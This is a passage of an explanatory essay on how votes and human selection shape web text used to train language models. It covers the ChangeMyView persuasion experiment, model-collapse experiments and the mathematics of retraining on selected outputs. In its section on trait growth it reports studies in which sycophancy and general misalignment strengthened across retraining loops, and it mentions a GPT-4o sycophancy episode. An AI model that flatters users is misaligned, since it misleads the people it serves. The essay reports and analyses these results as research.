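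Stack Overflow's answers are harder to classify because they are often short and full of code. In 2023, the company behind the site told its volunteer moderators to stop relying on detectors, saying these tools led to too many false accusations. Many moderators went on strike in response.

### Choosing before posting

JourneyDB, a dataset of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, is the clearest example of selection before posting. A user typed a request, such as "butterfly going to the bathroom", and Midjourney produced four pictures. The user could then ask for a larger version of a favourite, and only enlarged pictures entered the dataset (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*).

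A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, far less than Gwern's choice among 1,024, but users made such choices for a very large number of pictures. They also knew what they had asked for and could compare the results at a glance. The dataset leaves out the rejected pictures, so a model trained on it gets only the ones people preferred. A formal model of retraining on selected outputs is also based on this kind of choice.

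Ferbach and colleagues write that there is "strong evidence" that people have selected much of the synthetic data on the web, but their examples are collections of images. One of these collections, LAION-Aesthetics, used a reward model trained on human ratings to select pictures, instead of having a person choose each one. DataComp-LM's classifier similarly extended Reddit votes to the rest of the web.

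Selection among text outputs leaves less evidence. A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, and a user who dislikes it can ask again, edit it or give up. If the user posts an answer, the page doesn't show how many drafts came before it. The member who posted the faulty database command might have rejected two worse ones or accepted the first without reading it.

Experiments can show how much people edit model-written text. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on 258 English essays and scientific texts that recruited writers produced together with current models. In the median text, the model produced 77% of the tokens, so the writers contributed a substantial part. However, the figure excludes the drafts they threw away, and people recruited for a study may take more care than someone answering a forum question.

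Reddit users who post machine-written comments also seem to write many comments themselves. La Cava and colleagues detected machine text in roughly 10% to 40% of these users' comments, depending on the month. Some users may post a model's answer only when it looks good, which would be a form of selection. Others may use a model when they don't feel like writing, and it isn't possible to tell the two apart from comment histories.

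Since August 2025, English Wikipedia has allowed administrators to quickly delete articles with clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as phrases addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. Someone who removes those phrases but checks none of the facts can still get past the rule.

### Pages written without a reader

He and Govindan describe 18 sites that shared one advertising account and held over 290,000 articles. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed every article to an invented author with a generated portrait. Reading all the articles at two minutes each would take one person nearly five years of full-time work, so probably no one checked more than a small sample. On another site, every car-maintenance guide published after ChatGPT's release began with a stray formatting code of the kind chatbots put around web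 pages. Anyone who read the first line before publishing would probably have removed it.

Many such sites make money whether or not visitors like them. In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of others. The mostly machine-written sites were less likely to invite subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%) and seemed to depend on single visits. A visitor who arrives from a search and sees an advertisement earns the owner money even if they leave disappointed. Another group of 32 sites carried no advertisements and apparently existed to link to sites that paid for better search rankings.

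In 2025, Bing ranked mostly machine-written sites only slightly lower than others in searches for how-to advice, with a median rank of 12 instead of 11. At least one such site appeared in the top 20 results for 63.5% of the searches.

Links from other sites are a weak form of human judgement of these pages. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain more highly if many well-linked domains link to it. Machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group of domains and 27.5% in the lowest-ranked. The difference remained when they compared pages similar in language, length and type of domain. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less machine text. Some of the difference may reflect age, since new sites have had little time to attract links.

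An article that nobody checked may still be accurate. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from monthly samples of new sites and found no significant connection between the share of machine text and the share of claims that proved false. The result is somewhat reassuring, but they compared only 33 months, and checkers working from web searches could easily miss subtle errors. It also doesn't help a developer tell good pages from bad. The articles about eggs may be mostly accurate, but they have no votes or corrections to show which ones are not.

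### How voters treat machine-written answers

Reddit users seem to vote on model-written comments much as they vote on human ones when nobody discloses that a model wrote them. La Cava and colleagues found no consistent difference in vote scores between the two in 76 of 102 combinations of forum and month. Model-written comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one. Chance alone would produce about five differences, so the advantage in some forums is probably real.

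Ten of the 25 came from a relationship advice forum. On average, a machine-written comment there was 28 percentage points more likely to outscore a human one than to be outscored by it. This fits La Cava and colleagues' finding that machine comments on support forums had a warm, supportive tone.

Timing may explain part of the advantage. The researchers matched comments by forum and month, but not by thread or by how soon after the question they appeared. Someone with a chatbot can post a long, orderly reply within minutes, and early comments get more votes. Another seven of the 25 results came from the forum for teenagers, in a period that began before ChatGPT's release. Much of the early machine text there was repetitive and unpunctuated, so its high scores are poor evidence that voters had recognised good answers.

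Readers can miss errors in model-written programming answers. Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found errors in 52% of them. They then asked 12 programmers to compare some of these answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, often because it was thorough and well phrased, and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes than that early version, but their remaining errors may be harder to spot, and fluent prose can still hide a mistake such as a missing condition in a database command.

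Disclosing AI involvement changes how people judge a text. In experiments published in 2024, Moritz Reis and two colleagues showed people identical medical advice with different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if the label mentioned AI, even when it also said a doctor was involved. Goyal and colleagues report that when Reddit launched Reddit Answers, its clearly labelled AI search feature, many users dismissed it as "AI garbage".

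Votes on model-written text cause problems for training whether or not readers know that a model wrote it. Readers who don't know are judging the text itself, but their votes reward polish, which models produce easily. When authorship is disclosed, a low score may express disapproval of AI in general, and a model that learns from such scores could learn to sound less like a model without becoming more accurate. Hiding authorship probably produces more useful votes, but it keeps readers from knowing that a model wrote what they are reading.

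### Why Stack Overflow banned machine-written answers

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, within days of its release. They explained that the answers were often wrong but looked right and took almost no effort to produce. People were posting thousands of them, and checking one often required someone with expert knowledge to read it closely, so the volunteers who maintained the site's quality could not keep up.

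This was a problem of capacity. Suppose volunteers can properly check 1,000 answers a day. They can check every answer if people post 1,000, but only a fifth of them if people post 5,000. The unchecked answers may still get votes from readers who like how they look. A large volume of plausible text can therefore make votes less reliable even if everyone judges answers as well as before.

Bans also have drawbacks. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites research that found declines in questions and answers after communities banned machine-written content. It also notes that models can make contributors' answers more readable, so a ban excludes some useful help. A site that allows machine text but requires a label would keep more of these contributions, though readers might vote based on the label instead of the content.

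### The ChangeMyView experiment

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Unlike an upvote, a delta records a specific effect on the person the comment addressed.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 machine-written comments there. Some were written as if by people with relevant personal experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers said they had read each comment before posting it, so this text did pass through human selection.

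According to a draft of the results, the machine-written comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of ordinary commenters. The comparison is weak because the human comments came from whoever replied, with whatever effort they made, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive a human or a machine reply. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After strong criticism, the researchers decided not to publish, so the results have never passed peer review.

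The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed machine-written comments, and that the accounts had deceived people about painful personal subjects. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to justify the study and that telling people would have ruined it. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and announced stricter reviews.

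The experiment also shows a risk of training on such reactions. People who awarded a delta may have sincerely changed their minds, partly because they believed the writer had lived through the events described. A preference model trained on those deltas could learn that invented personal stories persuade people, even if every delta were confirmed to come from a real person.

### Fewer people to vote

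*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) warns that chatbots could displace "the very human behavior that generated their original training data". It compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. It estimates that ChatGPT's release reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16% relative to these sites. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) also reports declines in new users, questions and comments on Stack Overflow, but says it is too early to attribute them to language models.

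The decline has continued. The site's public data show about 4,000 new questions in December 2025, compared with around 200,000 a month in its busiest years. Activity was already falling before ChatGPT, so chatbots are not the only cause. Reddit has fared better, at least in its communities for factual questions, where *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* found no decline.

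In the first months after ChatGPT's release, the average Stack Overflow post scored about the same as before. The loss was mainly that people wrote and judged fewer posts, and questions that are no longer posted receive no votes. Losing voters makes each score less certain without biasing it. In the earlier example, where each voter has a 55% chance of favouring the better answer, cutting the number of voters from 101 to 11 lowers the majority's accuracy from 84% to 63%.

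People now ask chatbots many of these questions, and they give their reactions there too. A programmer who tells a chatbot that its command would have emptied the table is making the same correction as the forum member, but only the company that runs the chatbot can see it. Companies with many users therefore gain a training signal that the public web loses.

### Votes that do not come from people

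Automated accounts can vote as well as write. Glenski and Weninger's program, for example, voted on Reddit. Neither Reddit nor Stack Overflow reveals who cast a vote, so outsiders cannot measure how common automated votes are. Both companies try to remove coordinated votes, but a crawler can collect only the total that remains.

Automated votes do more harm when they favour the same answer. With 100 random votes added to those of the 101 people in the example, the better answer still wins about 76% of the time. With 11 automated votes that all favour the worse answer, it wins less than half the time. Random votes weaken the signal, but more human votes can compensate for them. A small coordinated group can remove the signal from any close contest, and anyone who sells votes has good reason to coordinate them.

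Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to act on their own. Only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Soon after the launch, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents. The site also had no way to check whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person using a simple script. A high score on Moltbook could therefore reflect the judgements of many models, the instructions of one owner or votes cast by a script.

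Even genuine votes by agents are not human feedback. They may contain some information, but tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that models are less reliable at spotting errors they could not have fixed themselves. If agents built on similar models both write and vote, a thousand votes may provide no more information than one. A developer who treats those scores as human reactions would be training the next model on the preferences of earlier models.

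## Retraining on outputs nobody selected: when models collapse and when they do not

If nobody reads a model-written page before posting it, or only bots vote on it, the page enters the next training set without any human judgement. To know how much human reactions improve a model that trains on its own outputs, we first need to know what happens to the model without them.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues describe two stages of what they call model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024; preprint 2023). Early on, a model loses information about rare content. Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. Both stages can happen even if every model learns as well as its data allow.

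### How rare items disappear

Suppose that one in 1,000 answers in a collection concerns an obscure database program. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new answers. The chance that none of them mentions the program is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the next model trains only on those answers, its training data contains nothing about the program, so neither that model nor any later one in the loop can write about it.

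If the program survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 63% after three rounds and 84% after ten. For a subject ten times as common, the chance after ten rounds is about 18%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time a word takes to disappear from a model retrained on its own outputs grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text.

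In this process, each answer, good or bad, keeps its share on average from one round to the next, but chance gains and losses add up until only one answer remains. Each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. In the earlier forum, where 20% of the answers are correct, the loop would therefore end with a correct answer one time in five. If people selected among the outputs, that probability could change.

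Real language models don't copy proportions this literally. They give some probability to text they have never seen, so a lost subject could in principle return. But a model would have to reconstruct it from related material, and could easily invent something false instead.

### How estimation errors build up

Errors also accumulate when a model learns a general pattern instead of separate items. In the usual example, someone fits a Gaussian, a bell curve defined by its mean and variance, to n samples, draws n new samples from the fitted curve, fits another Gaussian to those, and so on.

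The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

E[σ²_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²_t.

With 100 samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, 0.99^100 or about 37% of it is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, as did Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. The variance shrinks because each round's error multiplies its current value, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves it at 99% of where it started. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the variance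 shrinks in nearly all the others.

The mean also drifts by about σ/√n per round, so the curve moves away from the original as it narrows. Larger samples slow both effects. According to Suresh and colleagues, the standard deviation falls to zero after roughly n rounds, which would mean millions of rounds for a loop with millions of samples per round.

Some errors would remain even with unlimited samples. A single bell curve cannot represent a population with two peaks, and the training procedure may favour some patterns over others. Shumailov and colleagues treat these as secondary causes that can reduce or worsen collapse.

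### What happened when new data replaced the old

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had the model continue each 64-token block with 64 tokens of its own. The continuations became the training text for the next generation, and they repeated this for nine generations. They ran each experiment five times.

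The researchers measured performance on real test text by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower is better. The model's perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. For the runs that kept no original text, the paper reports a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Performance fell only slightly in other runs, which mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation. Those runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

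In later generations, a larger share of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model gave a high probability, as expected when rare content is lost. But later models also generated sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and roughly doubled the perplexity.

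The models generated text with beam search, which makes collapse more likely because it looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from beam search. But each generation continued passages of real text, which tied the loop to human writing and made collapse less likely.

Alemohammad and colleagues worked with images and trained every model from scratch. They used StyleGAN2 to generate photographs of faces and a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, to generate handwritten digits. They measured how realistic the outputs were (quality) and how much of the real data's range they covered (variety).

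When each generation trained only on random outputs of the previous one, both quality and variety fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth the digits were illegible. The researchers then adjusted the generators to produce more typical pictures, which trades variety for quality. The digits now stayed realistic, but variety fell faster, until the model drew essentially one version of each digit. Someone who inspects outputs one at a time can therefore miss that a model is losing most of its variety.

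Adding a fixed set of real pictures to the training data slowed the decline but did not stop it. With enough fresh real pictures in every generation, neither quality nor variety declined, and the eventual result did not depend on how good the first model was.

### Adding new data to the old

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that experiments should add each model's outputs to the existing data instead of replacing it, because the earlier web still exists after a developer finishes a model.

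In one study, researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the current model wrote a new collection of the same size. A freshly initialised model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The error on the original kind of story rose from round to round for every model they tried when training used only the new stories, but stayed level or fell when it used all of them.

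Part of this advantage could come from the amount of data, which grows with each round of accumulation. To check, the researchers gave the replacement runs equally large collections of purely generated stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered in itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those originals, which suggests that a fixed reference matters more for stability than human authorship does, though a model that stays close to such a reference will also reproduce the reference's faults.

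A simple regression shows why accumulation helps. Let the true relationship be y = x · w* + noise, where x has d independent components of equal variance and the noise has variance σ². Each round fits the weights w to data, then uses them to generate T new values of y with fresh noise. If the new data replace the old, the expected test error after n rounds is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n.

Each round adds as much error as the first, so the total grows without limit. If the new data join the old, the noise from round i enters the fitted weights with a factor of 1/i, because that batch is only one of i. The error is an average of squares, so the factor becomes 1/i²:

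σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d / (T − d − 1) · π²/6.

Since π²/6 is about 1.64, the error never rises more than about 64% above the first model's. The table compares the two rules with an intermediate one, in which each round uses only new outputs but more of them than the last.

| Training data in each round | Error after 100 rounds, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| Newest outputs only, always the same amount | 100 times |
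| Newest outputs only, in growing amounts | 5.2 times |
| Original data and all outputs so far | 1.6 times |

The intermediate rule delays the growth but doesn't prevent it, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. With a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images and reconstructs them, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with a smaller dataset and a different kind of model, in which performance fell quickly despite accumulation. They do not know why the results differ.

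Even when the error stays bounded, models may not improve. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes limiting the damage, so that performance levels off below that of the first model, from preventing it, so that later models are at least as good as the first. It reports that no method had achieved prevention in a closed loop without outside information. More recent work may have changed this. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which models improved by training on their own outputs under certain conditions.

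### How much real data a loop needs

Under accumulation, the share of original data can fall towards zero because the generated part keeps growing. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) studied loops with reference data, where every round's training set includes real data. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the field, Bertrand and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded if the first model is good enough and the share of real data does not fall to zero.

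The proof also assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, which keeps successive models close together. Schaeffer and colleagues object that they know of no leading model pretrained this way. They add that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The regression with accumulating data, for example, is stable without meeting them.

Elvis Dohmatob and others, quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, are more pessimistic. They hold that degradation generally persists unless the generated share of the data shrinks towards zero. This conflicts less with the accumulation results than it seems to, because they compare the loop with a model trained on real data alone, and a loop can do worse than that model without getting worse for ever.

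When the accumulated data is too large to use in full, developers may also train on only part of it. In the experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed, the error then appeared to level off, but there was no proof that it must.

Models also learn from one another's outputs, often without anybody intending it, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats these exchanges as a network and finds that a model's collapse depends on whether it receives data, directly or through other models, from models that have no stable source. A model trained entirely on generated text can remain stable if the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources. A developer's model could still become unstable from training on a competitor's outputs, even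 if the developer has a clean archive of its own.

### Several meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. For some researchers, any increase in error over training on real data counts. Others require the error to grow without limit, or look for the loss of rare content, the loss of almost all variety, or the appearance of content unlike anything in the real data. The same experiment can therefore count as collapse in one paper and as its absence in another:

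| Result | Did the error rise? | Did it grow without limit? | Did variety or detail disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with accumulating data | yes, by up to 64% | no | does not apply |
| StyleGAN2 faces with a fixed set of real pictures | yes, it doubled by the fifth round | no, it then levelled off | yes |
| Autoencoder faces with accumulating data | yes, slowly | unclear | yes |

Alemohammad and colleagues saw the StyleGAN2 result as a failure, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the fact that the same curve levelled off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

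The meaning of "collapse" can shift even within one paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the perplexity of the OPT models in the 2023 preprint rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The decline was limited, but the preprint still counted it as collapse, partly because strange new sequences had appeared.

In the Gaussian example, whether the loop "diverges" depends on how the variance is estimated. With the unbiased estimate, the expected squared distance of the mean from its starting point grows by σ²/n every round, without limit. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance shrinks quickly enough that this expected distance never exceeds σ². Yet under both estimates, almost every run ends with no variety at all. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should ask what will probably happen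 in one run, since a developer has only one sequence of models, not an average over many.

Researchers also disagree about how quickly models collapse. In the model with separate items, the expected number of rounds until only one item remains is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Publicly available human text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, if we take the model literally, people could train trillions of successive models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But total collapse is the last stage, and an item that occurs only once in the original text can vanish in the first round, however large the collection is.

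They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error under realistic conditions, because data accumulate and developers get better at filtering them. They do expect some rare content to disappear, but cannot say how much or how fast. This is probably the best reading of the evidence so far, but it depends on a judgement about which experiments resemble practice. In December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still found no general definition of collapse.

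### Whether a model's traits grow

A loop might also strengthen a habit, such as flattery, while the text remains fluent. Roe and colleagues tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, general misalignment, a belief in luck, and "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone. They first fine-tuned a model on examples of a trait. In each later cycle, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on outputs from the previous cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a run as growth if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

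In chat-style fine-tuning, most traits faded or stayed level. Belief in luck grew when the researchers began with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 new ones per cycle. With 26 initial examples, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made traits last longer but did not make them stronger, and with enough data the traits lasted at least 20 cycles.

The researchers then repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random choices made after training the first model. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, and belief in luck grew again in none. When they retrained the first model as well, neither trait grew again. Growth in these runs seems to depend largely on chance, though clearly less so for sycophancy than for belief in luck.

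Another set of experiments used free-form documents, which are closer to web text. Growth occurred in 12 of 270 runs (about 4%). Those 12 runs involved bliss, misalignment and pessimism about the shares of the chip maker Nvidia, but not sycophancy.

Restarting from the original model probably explains much of this stability. Each new copy starts without the trait and has to relearn it from the generated examples, and imperfect learning weakens it. The restarts therefore limit drift somewhat as reference data would. When a trait grew stronger, the text also tended to get worse. One model that had become very superstitious ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

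The results changed when the researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate preference model. They always marked the newest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each cycle continued from the last model, belief in luck and bliss grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. The sentences became much shorter, but the automatic judge still rated the answers as fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

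No people made those choices, so the experiment shows what a constant preference would do but does not show that users have one. Still, its setup is closer to a company repeatedly updating the same chatbot on users' ratings than to pretraining a new model. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate to grow in that setting, and the GPT-4o episode gives some reason to agree. Restarting from the original model would limit the danger, but the developer would have to train in every useful change again.

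The evidence is limited to twelve questions per trait, small amounts of data and two families of models. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 was repeatedly trained on its own articles. Their results are evidence against runaway growth of a trait in ordinary retraining, but do not rule it out at the scale of a commercial model.

### No confirmed case in a deployed model

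Researchers have not established that any deployed model collapsed because of machine-written text on the web. The clearest demonstrations of collapse come from experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained small models on model outputs, mostly with little or no original data. Commercial models have kept improving while machine-written pages have multiplied, which counts against a rapid general decline.

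That improvement is weaker evidence about rare content. Better training methods and more computing power can raise average scores even as a model loses its knowledge of an obscure dialect or an old database program that few tests cover. Outsiders also cannot see how much generated text a developer kept, or compare the finished model with one trained without that text.

In 2026, ChatGPT began to mention goblins far more often, and some commentators called this a symptom of model collapse. The change is weak evidence of collapse because preference training can also produce new verbal habits. A convincing test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on a web crawl that includes machine-written pages and one on the same amount of text without them, and compare how accurately they answer questions about rare subjects. Repeating the comparison over several generations of models would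 show whether the gap grows.

Developers already have some protection against collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies hold large collections of text from before generated pages became common. But those collections contain nothing about later events, new software or changes in language. To cover these, developers need recent human writing or a way to tell which recent machine-written pages are worth learning from.

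## Retraining on outputs that people selected: reward rises and variety falls

People curate machine-written text whenever they throw away one draft and post another, and this changes what the next model learns even if nobody records the choice. Ferbach and colleagues showed that when every round of retraining uses only outputs selected in this way, the average reward rises towards the highest level that the first model could reach, while all less popular outputs gradually disappear.

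### How a pick becomes a weight

Suppose a model in round t produces the output x with probability p_t(x). A person looks at K independent outputs and picks one by the Bradley-Terry rule. Since x could be any of the K outputs in the group, its share of all picks is

p_t(x) · E[K · e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y_1)} + … + e^{r(y_{K−1})})],

where y_1 to y_{K−1} are the other outputs in the group and E averages over all the groups the person might have seen.

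The next model trains on the picks. As in ordinary pretraining, its loss is lowest when it reproduces the shares in its training text, so with enough data and a flexible enough model this expression is also p_{t+1}(x). In a large group, the sum under the fraction line comes close to K times the average of e^r. The K then cancels, which leaves

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^r].

Each further round multiplies by e^{r(x)} again, so after t rounds

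p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^{t·r(x)}.

Preference training with a penalty weight β produces π_ref(x) · e^{r(x)/β}, up to a constant. This matches the result of t rounds of posting and retraining when β = 1/t, so ten rounds change a model as much as preference training with a penalty weight of 0.1. A developer who trains on preferences chooses β and then stops, but on the web nobody chooses it and the penalty weakens with every round.

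Preference training usually needs a reward for each output, or pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. This loop needs only the posted outputs, because the person already compared them with the rejected ones when choosing what to post. If good answers make up 20% of the drafts and 43% of the posts, a model that imitates the posts will write good answers 43% of the time. This supports Gwern's premise that training can extract people's judgements, at least when the judgement is a choice of what to post.

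### Four rounds on the forum

Suppose 20% of a model's draft answers are good, and a good draft has a weight e^r of 3, compared with 1 for a bad one. With large groups, each round triples the odds of a good answer, from 1:4 to 3:4, then 9:4, 27:4 and 81:4. The table shows the share of good answers for several group sizes, and for a loop in which half of each round's training text is reference data with 20% good answers.

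| Round | Large groups | Groups of four | Pairs | Large groups, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 34% | 28% | 31% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 | 87% | 72% | 50% | 43% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% | 62% | 45% |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46% |

Pairs work more slowly than large groups because many pairs offer no useful choice. In the first round, 64% of pairs contain two bad drafts and 4% contain two good ones. The person's choice matters only in the remaining 32%. They pick the good draft in three-quarters of those, so 4% + 24% = 28% of the selected drafts are good. Pairs take eight rounds to reach the share of good drafts that large groups reach in four.

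The first round with large groups gives the same 43% as the forum's vote threshold did earlier, because both favour good answers by three to one. A developer can apply that threshold to a given collection only once, but in the loop each new model writes new drafts for people to choose from, so the effect of a modest preference accumulates over the rounds.

### Why reward rises and variety falls

The gain in each round depends on how much the outputs differ. Write w for the weight e^r. With large groups, the average weight changes by exactly

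E_{t+1}[w] − E_t[w] = Var_t(w) / E_t[w].

In the forum example, the average reward starts at 1.4 and the variance at 0.64, so the first round raises the average by 0.64/1.4, or 0.46. The second round adds 0.53, because good and bad answers are then more evenly mixed. The third and fourth add 0.36 and 0.16, because fewer bad answers remain.

For groups of any size, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the gain is at least

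((K − 1)/K) · Var_t(w) / e^{r*},

where r* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs reach. The average cannot rise above e^{r*}, so the gains must eventually shrink to nothing, and the variance with them. What remains is the set of outputs with reward r*, in the proportions that the first model gave them. If people like two correct answers exactly equally, both survive.

Exact ties are rare, though, and small preferences compound. Suppose readers slightly favour terse answers over equally correct thorough ones, with weights of 1.1 and 1. If both start with the same share, terse answers make up 72% of the total after ten rounds and over 99% after fifty. No single round would look like a serious loss of variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short commentary on Gwern's site, describes the same difficulty with preference training in general, where individual outputs look polished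 and the loss shows only across a large collection.

Selection removes content that people like less, however large the sample, whereas without selection, content disappears by chance because samples are finite. When samples are finite, the two effects combine, so human selection can help rare content survive if people value it and speed up its loss if they overlook it. Without selection, a subject with one answer in 1,000 had a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. If its answers have three times the usual weight, that chance falls to about 5%. If they have a third of the usual weight, perhaps because few readers care about an obscure database program, it rises to about 72%.

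Variety falls faster when a second selector has the same tastes as the first. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner filters its training data and the public then decides which outputs to upvote and share. If both favour good answers by three to one and both choices shape the next model's data, the weights multiply to nine to one, and the share of good answers rises from 20% to 69% in one round. But the paper also proves that content outside the owner's and the public's shared favourites shrinks exponentially.

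They also ran a small version with text, fine-tuning GPT-2 on short sentences from Wikipedia. In each round, the owner chose 1,000 sentences and the public chose 1,000. When both rules favoured sentences of exactly four words, the outputs settled at about four words within ten rounds, with very little variation. Sentence length is a trivial preference and a program made the choices, but the result shows that the narrowing can occur in a real language model.

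As the outputs become more alike, further selection also achieves less, because a person choosing among four nearly identical answers has little to choose between. *Generative AI mode collapse* makes a related point about preference-trained chatbots, whose samples vary so little that generating many and keeping the best gains less than it should. A developer who relies on people's choices therefore has a reason to preserve variety, even if reward is the only goal.

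### What reference data changes

Reference data pull each new model back towards a fixed source. If half of the training text is reference data, the share g of good answers in the forum example settles where

g = ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 3g / (1 + 2g).

The first term comes from the reference data and the second from the selected outputs. Solving for the share of good answers gives about 46%. Bad answers never disappear because every round includes more of them from the reference data. The share of good answers settles at 88% with 10% reference data and at 23% with 90%. More reference data preserve more of the original variety, including the bad answers.

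Ferbach and colleagues proved two general results for such mixtures when the first model matches the reference data. If the outputs differ in reward, the average of e^r always stays above its starting value. If selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each round's data, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference, measured by KL divergence. The second condition is demanding, since with groups of four, more than three-quarters of the data must be reference data. But a loop can be stable without meeting it, as in the forum example.

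For a web crawl, the obvious choice of reference data is text from before machine-written pages became common. Such text can preserve rare content that later readers neglect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* suggests choosing reference data to preserve particular qualities at the lowest collection cost.

### How much a choice can teach

Gwern's example of choosing one output out of 1,024 gave a ceiling of 10 bits. A more exact measure is how far the selected outputs differ from the model's ordinary ones. Suppose a person always picks the best of n outputs and there are no ties. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that are worse than a given one. For a random output, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the density is n·u^{n−1}, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the picks gives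 the KL divergence from the old model to the new:

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

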